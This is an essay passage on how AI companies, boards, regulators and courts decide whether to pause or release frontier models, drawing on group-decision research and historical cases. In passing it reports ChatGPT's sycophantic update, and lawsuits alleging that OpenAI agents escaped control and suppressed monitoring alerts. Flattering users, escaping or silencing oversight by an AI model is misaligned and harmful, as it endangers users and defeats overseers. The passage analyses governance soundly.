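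*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users in an A/B test were more likely to return daily to an update known internally as HH, and daily return had become an important measure for the product team. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH praised people too readily and did too much to keep them talking.

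The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss that problem. Perhaps the discussion never reached the formal test results. If so, the decision-makers were in a similar position to Aldrich, who knew less than people a few levels below him.

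The favourable evidence was also less varied than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model to earn users' approval, then used their approval to judge it in the A/B test. Flattery can win approval in both training and testing, so the test was likely to favour a flattering model. The vibe check was the only part of the process where flattery could count as a fault.

OpenAI's correction was incomplete. It went back to a March version, GG, although Sam Altman soon said that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn version, HH, was in general use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, and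 the count doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused them.

In its review, OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat deception, unreliability and problems of personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was human judgement and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
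- It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

The promise to block a launch on human judgement comes closest to what Vaughan recommends, because it lets a hunch stop a release. But the review doesn't specify who can block a launch or how many testers must agree. The commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A team with that goal still has a reason to prefer a model that keeps people talking.

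### One week of tests in 2024

OpenAI had already faced complaints about rushed testing when it first launched GPT-4o in May 2024. In a Washington Post report, three people said that safety staff had felt pressure to hurry the tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. The testers had one week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged the launch had been stressful, and the company promised more time in future. A member of the testing team said a week had been enough, though the schedule had been "squeezed". The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. The team had also agreed with executives that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. This precaution was useful because a bad result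 would not have forced OpenAI to cancel the event.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outside testers tried various versions of the model from early March to late June. This supports OpenAI's claim that its testing was extensive, but some of the testing took place after the launch, and it doesn't answer the complaint about the final week.

### How many people should it take to stop a release?

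A group's errors depend partly on its rule for turning opinions into a decision. Suppose five reviewers judge a model independently. Each spots a real danger 60% of the time and wrongly flags a safe model 10% of the time. If any one of them can stop the release, a danger gets through only when all five miss it, which happens about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). But the group also stops 41% of safe models, because all five clear a safe model only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

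The table compares this rule with others. The last column reuses the invented case in which a model has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm and a pause costs $1 billion.

| Who must object to stop the release | Dangers caught | Safe models stopped | Expected cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99% | 41% | $0.44 billion |
| Any two of five | 91% | 8% | $0.27 billion |
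| A majority of five | 68% | Under 1% | $0.66 billion |
| All five | 8% | Almost none | $1.85 billion |
| One reviewer deciding alone | 60% | 10% | $0.91 billion |

Requiring two objections to pause a deployment catches more dangers and stops fewer safe models than relying on one reviewer. A majority vote misses almost a third of the dangers. Requiring all five reviewers to object is worse than pausing every time, which would cost $1 billion per decision.

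OpenAI's training guidelines resemble the "any one" rule, because each senior reviewer can veto a training run. For releases, the error rate depends on how many doubters it takes to persuade the chief executive.

The best rule also depends on how long a stop lasts. A company could tolerate a 41% rate of false stops if each lasted only a day. It could let any single reviewer order a short stop for further checks and require two reviewers to extend it.

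### Why five opinions may be worth little more than one

These figures assume that the reviewers err independently, which colleagues rarely do. Suppose all five read the same report, and that report shows signs of a danger in only 75% of the cases where one exists. Each reviewer notices those signs 80% of the time, so each still catches 60% of dangers. But the group can't catch more than 75%, even if any one member can stop the release. Missed dangers rise from about 1% to 25%, and a sixth reviewer hardly helps. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025. Its test results included no score for sycophancy, so more people reading them would still not have seen one.

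Shared incentives can also keep reviewers from reporting dangers they notice. Suppose the reviewers own shares in the company, or don't want to be the person who delayed the launch, and each mentions only half of the dangers they notice. Each then reports 30% of real dangers instead of 60%. The group still catches 83% if one objection is enough, but only 16%, down from 68%, if a majority must object. Pressure also tends to affect everyone at once, so reviewers are likely to withhold the most about the launches that matter most to the company.

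People also influence each other in good faith. Lund testified that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed. That is a reasonable response to an expert's surprise, but it meant that Lund's opinion was partly based on Hardy's. If the next person treats Lund's agreement as separate evidence, the group counts Hardy's opinion more than once.

### Dissent and private judgement

One common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured choice. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey tested this in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002) with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups started out agreeing, others had a member who preferred a different option, and some of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how far the groups sought out information that supported their existing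 preference. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

The dissent reports on OpenAI's training runs will therefore probably work better if the people who write them have real doubts. But Boisjoly had real doubts about the Challenger launch, and he had no power to delay it.

Groups also tend to talk about what everyone already knows. In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy Lauretta McLeod combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. In these experiments, each member receives some facts that the others lack, and the group can find the best answer only by pooling them. Such groups were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had the full information. A chair can reduce this risk by asking each person what they know that isn't in the report.

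Writing judgements privately keeps reviewers from influencing each other. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students answer factual questions several times. When students could see each other's estimates, their answers became more alike without the group becoming more accurate. A review team that speaks in turn might likewise become more confident without learning anything.

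The Delphi method collects judgements anonymously, shows everyone a summary and lets them revise their answers. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the method. Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. They did better than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. These results are encouraging, but most such experiments use questions with known answers and participants who lose nothing by being honest. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch may understate the risk even when answering anonymously.

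Asking reviewers for private judgements takes little time, so it is worth trying. Before a launch meeting, each reviewer could write down a probability of serious harm, the main reason for it and whether to stop. The chair would then read out all the answers before giving an opinion. Before the Challenger launch, this would have shown NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center that Thiokol's engineers still objected after their managers changed position.

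### Who the reviewers work for

Private answers don't change what a reviewer stands to gain, but a company can change that by having safety staff report to someone outside the product team. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, offers some evidence from banks. During the crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profitability than those where the officer reported to the chief executive. The banks chose their own reporting lines, though, so those whose officer reported to the board may simply have been more careful already.

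A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence about incentives. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some of 473 factories for a different system. A central fund paid these factories' auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

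The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of who pays. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether an AI model is dangerous. Even so, the result suggests that an AI company should look at who hires, pays and promotes its reviewers, as well as whom they report to. A head of safety who reports to the board but receives a bonus for meeting launch dates still has a reason to approve a launch.

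Evidence from inside AI companies comes mostly from journalists and departing staff. The New York Times investigations of 2025 and 2026 describe employees whose warnings went unheeded, but they don't measure how often such warnings were right or how often executives acted on them. Companies could begin to find out by recording reviewers' private judgements before each launch and later comparing them with what happened, with some allowance for hindsight. They should include the models they held back, because otherwise they would learn only about the warnings they ignored.

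## To whom do the decision makers answer?

A record of reviewers' doubts is useful only if someone can demand to see it and act on it. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of public bodies in Europe, provides a way to check whether anyone can. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

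This definition of accountability is stricter than everyday usage. A company that publishes its test results is transparent, but it isn't accountable unless a particular forum examines them. The consequences can include a veto or something informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste and leave parliament to punish it.

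By this test, Amodei's November essay offered an explanation but not full accountability. He had no duty to write it, and readers could not force him to say what result would make Anthropic wait a year.

Decision makers answer to several groups that judge them by different standards, which Bovens calls the "problem of many eyes". A six-week delay might satisfy a regulator, who asks whether the company obeyed the law, but anger shareholders, who ask what the delay cost them.

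### The problem of many hands

A forum has to find out who made the decision before it can question anyone. In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decision that nobody seems responsible for it.

If one of OpenAI's models causes serious harm after its release, four parties can defend themselves, and all of them may be telling the truth. The testers can say they reported the model's score along with the weaknesses of the test, and the Safety Advisory Group can say it only gave advice. The chief executive can say he followed that advice, and the board can say nobody told it about a problem.

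Staff turnover can also separate decisions from the people who made them. Bovens describes newcomers who follow practices they didn't create and leave before their own ideas take effect, so the organisation is left with "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Several of OpenAI's safety leaders left in 2026, so the people applying a threshold from 2023 may never have worked with those who chose it.

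Bovens sets out four ways for a forum to deal with the problem:

- It can hold the organisation itself responsible, which avoids having to identify anyone.
- It can hold the person at the top responsible for everything and let that person deal with subordinates.
- It can hold every member responsible for the whole. This is unfair in a large organisation but can suit a small committee that decides together.
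- It can judge each person by their own contribution, which is the fairest approach but requires the forum to reconstruct who did what.

California has sued OpenAI as a company, and Florida has sued both the company and Altman. OpenAI's training guidelines make it easier to hold a particular person responsible by naming a senior leader for each training run. To do the same for a release, a court or other reviewing body would need a record of who advised what, including any dissent, and OpenAI doesn't promise to keep one.

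### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The board has the most direct power over a chief executive. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used that power to dismiss Sam Altman. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but gave no examples.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered him a job. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares that the crisis put at risk. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had supported the dismissal, also signed the letter. Altman returned after five days, and several directors who had opposed him left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025).

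When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, he was answering to the directors. Within days, the directors had to explain themselves to staff and investors, who were now judging them. Nobody disputed the board's legal right to fire him. But the company was worth little without its staff, and the directors had given the staff almost no reason to accept the decision.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. It concluded that the board had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. The board had not conducted a full inquiry or given him a chance to respond.

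Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Her account is compatible with the review, since directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety, even if they have no complaint about a particular product. But the board was not trying to stop a dangerous model.

A board that wants to stop an AI deployment would have to persuade staff and investors quickly, using evidence that may be preliminary and that the directors may be unable to publish without helping attackers.

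### Trustees and shareholders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can punish a bad decision only indirectly, by replacing the directors who tolerated it. The directors it chooses owe the same legal duties to the company and its shareholders as any other director. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic's shareholders have included the general public since 19 November 2026, when the company listed its shares after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. That benefit is the responsible development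 of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

This gives directors a legal defence if a shareholder complains about a delay, because they can reply that they had to weigh the public's safety. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that requirement, and at a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone injured by a dangerous model has no claim under this rule. The flexibility also protects directors who choose to release a model, and courts seldom overturn directors' business decisions anyway.

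Shareholders have sometimes held directors to account over safety. In 2021, a Delaware court allowed Boeing's shareholders to proceed with a lawsuit against its directors for failing to oversee the safety of the 737 MAX, after two crashes killed 346 people. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. The shareholders alleged that the board had no proper system for monitoring safety, so a board that listened to careful advice and then approved a harmful release would be much harder to sue.

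Investors can punish a delay far more easily, by selling their shares. When Anthropic announced its delays on 30 November, the shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45. This doesn't show that investors approved of the delays, because the shares might have risen anyway. Index funds had to buy them that day, and the price was already recovering. According to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian news report, it had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, below the offer price of $83. By the last close before the announcement, it had risen 24% to $91.88.

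Shareholders can also sue if a company misleads them. Anthropic's filing includes a warning about pauses, which makes it harder for investors to claim later that one surprised them.

### Staff who report a danger

Employees have no formal right to an explanation from the chief executive, but they often know more than any outside body and can leave or alert the authorities. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has protected those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep those who use it informed.

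The act protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. It doesn't list journalists or outside assessors. The omission could matter at OpenAI, which recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. The public doesn't know enough to judge whether OpenAI was right, but other employees may now hesitate to speak to an assessor, even one the company invited.

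Staff can also influence decisions by resigning. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Florida's attorney general quoted him in a court filing three weeks later. Staff pressure can also favor release, because employees with shares may resent a delay as much as safety researchers resent a hurried launch.

### What the law requires

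SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The act gives the state no power to approve or stop a release.

Since a company writes its own framework, it can also limit what the state can enforce. OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal obligations, and said in its announcement that the *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If OpenAI broke only one of those extra promises, such as the duty to halt development of a Critical model, it might not break the law. Anthropic also wrote a separate document for SB 53. Zvi concludes that, if it has to, a company will give the government one submission and keep another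 "for real".

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, with higher fines for repeat violations. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. This should help with a weakness of the other two laws: under those laws, the state learns about a company's compliance mostly from the company.

The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers took effect in August 2026.

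Developers can show that they comply with the act by following a voluntary code of practice, which is directly relevant to the problem of many hands. Companies that sign must document who manages each serious risk, who oversees that work, and who checks that the process is sound. They must give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information, and they must not retaliate against employees who raise concerns. They must also keep records of important risk decisions for at least ten years and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the code with AI companies' 2025 frameworks. It found that xAI's framework identified no oversight body and that neither xAI's nor Meta's mentioned an audit function.

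The US federal government has relied on promises and improvised orders. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

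In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes both cases and cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of regulation less transparent and less accountable than rules made under a statute.

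Critics with very different politics object to how little the government has to answer for its testing of AI models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, calls the nominally voluntary testing "a licensing system in disguise" and argues that companies have almost no way to dispute the result. Protect Democracy complains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* that officials have not disclosed the rules, the companies involved or the legal basis. In Bovens's terms, the government became the actor, and no forum could make it explain why it had stopped a model.

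### The California and Florida lawsuits

Courts can force a company to answer questions under oath, which few other forums can do. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face in July. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The complaint describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

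The state claims that OpenAI broke California's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that Bonta's figure of more than 80 incidents counts cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not confirmed attacks.

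California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the OpenAI Foundation and one by OpenAI's operating company, the penalties would total at most $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways. The state's other requests could cost OpenAI much more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to how the company operates and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

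OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified. It said it had worked extensively to understand and correct its models' behaviour, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

In Florida's broader case, Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Altman in June, alleging deceptive practices, negligence, failure to warn of risks and public nuisance, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. Much of the suit concerns children and ChatGPT's alleged role in violence. On 28 September, Uthmeier also asked the court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. To support the motion, he cited the industry's own calls for regulation, arguing that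 AI companies "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. It resumed training three days after Uthmeier filed the motion. OpenAI also said it would work with states on rules for the whole industry. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported that the judge had not yet ruled on the motion.

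Both states rely partly on what AI companies have said publicly. Bonta cites OpenAI's report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. A company that reveals a danger and then ignores it should be held accountable in this way. But this also gives companies' lawyers a reason to advise against publishing such reports, and regulators and researchers would then learn less.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

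OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on the day California sued. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised "deep access" to models, source code, training data and staff, and said the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

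Altman had promised more in September, when he matched Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee. thezvi welcomes the four projects but finds they fall well short of that promise. The assessors have no access to OpenAI's Slack and can talk only to certain staff. Apollo's team of six has four months, and Transluce has six weeks. METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour it had proposed. The three fired safety researchers all consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating for access that Altman had publicly promised.

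Under the terms for publication, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

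OpenAI has a reasonable case for some of these limits, since an outsider with full access could leak trade secrets or expose the model to theft. The more serious gap is that none of the four projects covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, so they are unlikely to show who makes its release decisions or on what advice. OpenAI also chose its assessors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the auditing experiment. The assessors can ask questions and publish a judgement, but someone else would have to impose any consequences.

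### Who can punish which mistake?

The table shows each forum's powers under the arrangements described above. "Informally" means that the forum can damage a company or its leaders but has no legal power over the decision.

| Forum | Wrongful release | Needless delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board | Yes, by reversing it or dismissing the chief executive | Yes, by dismissing the chief executive |
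| Anthropic's trust | Indirectly, by replacing directors | Indirectly, by replacing directors |
| Investors | Yes, by selling shares or, in extreme cases, suing directors | Yes, mainly by selling shares |
| Staff | Informally, by resigning or alerting authorities | Informally, by resigning |
| California and New York authorities | Only if the company also broke disclosure rules or its published framework | No |
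| European Commission | Yes, with fines or an order to withdraw the model | No |
| Courts | Yes, if someone proves a legal claim | Rarely, and mostly in suits by shareholders |
| Customers and the public | Informally, through lost business and reputation | Informally, through lost business and reputation |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | No | No |
| White House Accord | No | No |

Regulators punish only harmful or unlawful conduct, so the legal risk favours caution. But if a company delays a release, customers can switch to a rival within days, while a lawsuit over a release may take years and require proof that the model caused the harm. An executive who expects to have left by then may care more about losing customers than about the lawsuit.

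Some people affected by a decision to pause or release a model have no way to make the company explain it. They include a patient who misses a treatment because of a delay and a stranger whom a released model has put at risk but not yet harmed. Elected politicians are supposed to represent both, which is the main argument for giving a public body the final power to stop a model.

### Letting the government block a model

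In June, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, wanted the government to require tests for the most serious risks and block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models that month, the company objected to the method. It wanted a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", S&P Global reports. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said that the kind of letter his department uses for such orders doesn't necessarily get the same review by other agencies as a licence does.

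In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary, describes them:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
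- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, in a system modelled on bank supervision.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors, except for safety work.
- An expert agency would set capability thresholds that developers could not pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposes no values for them.

The law would apply only to frontier companies. States could pass stricter rules in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Together these measures would give the public a forum that can question companies before a release and impose consequences. Zvi supports the idea but doubts that the reports and tests would have "teeth", because a company that wanted to game them probably could. Common Dreams quotes safety experts and politicians who argue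 that the plan is too weak to stop the most dangerous advances.

The opposite complaint is that a testing agency would benefit large companies. David Sacks, the former Trump official who dared Anthropic to slow down, calls such an agency a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicts years of delay and "pure regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the agency that supervises it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says established developers can afford many lawyers and would help write rules that keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker. He also asks who would supervise the officials with the power to stop a model.

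This objection has some historical support. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, a US agency that controlled which airlines could fly and approved no new major carrier in 40 years. Amodei would regulate only models above a certain level of ability, so a start-up with a weaker model would face no barrier. Once it caught up, it would face a 90-day wait, which hurts a company with one new product more than one that can keep selling its older products.

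Leaving the decision to the companies would not remove this conflict of interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning. Karpf sees this as a reason for the public to set the pace. Sacks, however, distrusts both Amodei and the regulator Amodei wants.

An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked to the press, would have made officials go to court to block a model. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, explained that the Commerce Department could use an independent evaluator's assessment to support its case to a federal judge that a model had dangerous abilities and insufficient safeguards. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi attacks the draft mainly because it would have overridden some state laws in return for a federal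 standard he considers too weak.

A court hearing would protect a small company from an arbitrary or captured agency, because officials would have to justify the block to a judge. But it could also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the release, as happened the night before the Challenger launch. If tests can't show whether a model is dangerous or safe, a judge who requires proof of danger would allow its release, while an agency that requires proof of safety would block it, along with harmless models from companies that can't afford to wait.

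## How can a pause be judged when the feared harm never comes?

A judge or agency that blocks a model, or a company that pauses a release, may never learn whether the decision was right. If no harm follows, the pause may have prevented a disaster, or there may have been nothing to prevent. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous and the company holds it back completely. A year without harm leaves that chance at 2%, because the year would have been quiet whether or not the model was dangerous. If the company had released the model, and a dangerous model had a 50% chance of causing visible harm within a year, a quiet year would have lowered the estimate to about 1%.

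A company can be right to pause over a warning that is probably a false alarm, so even proof that the model was safe wouldn't show that the pause was a mistake.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The sedative was already on sale in West Germany and many other countries. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the month before. By law, Merrell could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

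Kelsey thought the safety data were too weak. She told Merrell its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, and did so again whenever she found the new material inadequate. Merrell contacted the FDA about 50 times and complained to her superiors. In February 1961, she read a doctor's letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for months. She began to wonder what the drug might do to a fetus, and in May she asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy.

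That November, the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. The drug harmed an estimated 10,000 or more children worldwide. The FDA later identified 17 of these children in the United States, where Merrell had handed out the drug for trials while its application was pending. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August 1962.

Other countries had allowed the sale of thalidomide, and the harm there showed what Kelsey's delay had prevented. If they had all waited too, her delay would have prevented the same harm in the United States, but Merrell could have gone on calling her obstructive. An AI company's pause might likewise look wise only after a rival releases a similar model and it does damage.

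### David Sencer and the swine flu vaccine

Early in 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with flu. As Harvey Fineberg recalled on WNYC Studios, one of them left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Tests found a swine flu virus of the type that people associated with the 1918 pandemic. In a March memorandum, David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), urged the government to vaccinate the whole country and asked for a decision within two weeks. President Ford agreed.

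More than 40 million Americans got the vaccine, but the disease never reappeared, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the next health secretary, Joseph Califano. The government suspended the programme in December, after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse or kill. The study puts the risk at about one death per two million people vaccinated, which implies about 20 deaths. Sencer lost his post in February 1977.

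*Reflections*, the study's chapter on lessons, mainly criticizes Sencer for combining decisions that had different deadlines. It doesn't fault him for preparing. Manufacturers had to start at once for the vaccine to be ready in time, but the government could have waited to decide whether to inject it. Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, had suggested making the vaccine and storing it, but he spoke so mildly that some colleagues barely remembered the suggestion.

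Sencer also refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic, although nearly every expert he heard from thought there would probably be none. Ford announced the programme in March without saying what might change his mind. By July there was still no sign of the disease, but his officials kept telling him that a pandemic was possible and its probability "unknown", so he had no grounds for stopping.

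### Judgement or luck?

Both officials tried to prevent a harm they couldn't prove. The outcomes explain much, but not all, of the difference in how people remember the two officials. One way to separate judgement from luck is to imagine the opposite outcome and ask whether the decision still looks reasonable.

If thalidomide had turned out to be safe, Americans would have waited longer for a sedative when they already had others. Kelsey's decision to withhold approval would still have been sound, because the company had not shown that its drug was safe, and she could approve it as soon as the company did.

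If swine flu had spread, Sencer would probably have been a hero. But Neustadt and Fineberg think a more cautious plan would have served the country well even then. The government could have stored the vaccine and set a public trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Leading sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months of the disease's return. That claim is convenient for the sceptics, and two months is a long time in a fast pandemic. Thirty years later, Sencer still argued that when lives are at stake, it is better to do too much than too little.

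So Kelsey's judgement is sound under either outcome, while Sencer's looks good only if the pandemic comes and spreads too fast for a stockpile to be used in time. He was unlucky, but his plan depended on luck more than it needed to. This comparison relies on hindsight, as *Reflections* partly concedes about its own advice.

### How outcomes distort judgement

People find it hard to ignore an outcome even when they know they should. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments in which people judged decisions after learning the result and everything the decision-maker had known. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85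 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Of the eight students who were asked, seven said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings. Those seven showed the bias anyway.

Another of the experiments is closer to a pause, because it tested how people react to the result of an option that nobody took. In one case, a man chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if they learned that it would have paid $300. Across all such pairs, the gap averaged about 5 points, half the effect of an outcome that really happened. People may judge a pause in a similar way, since they can easily take the absence of harm as a sign that release would have gone well.

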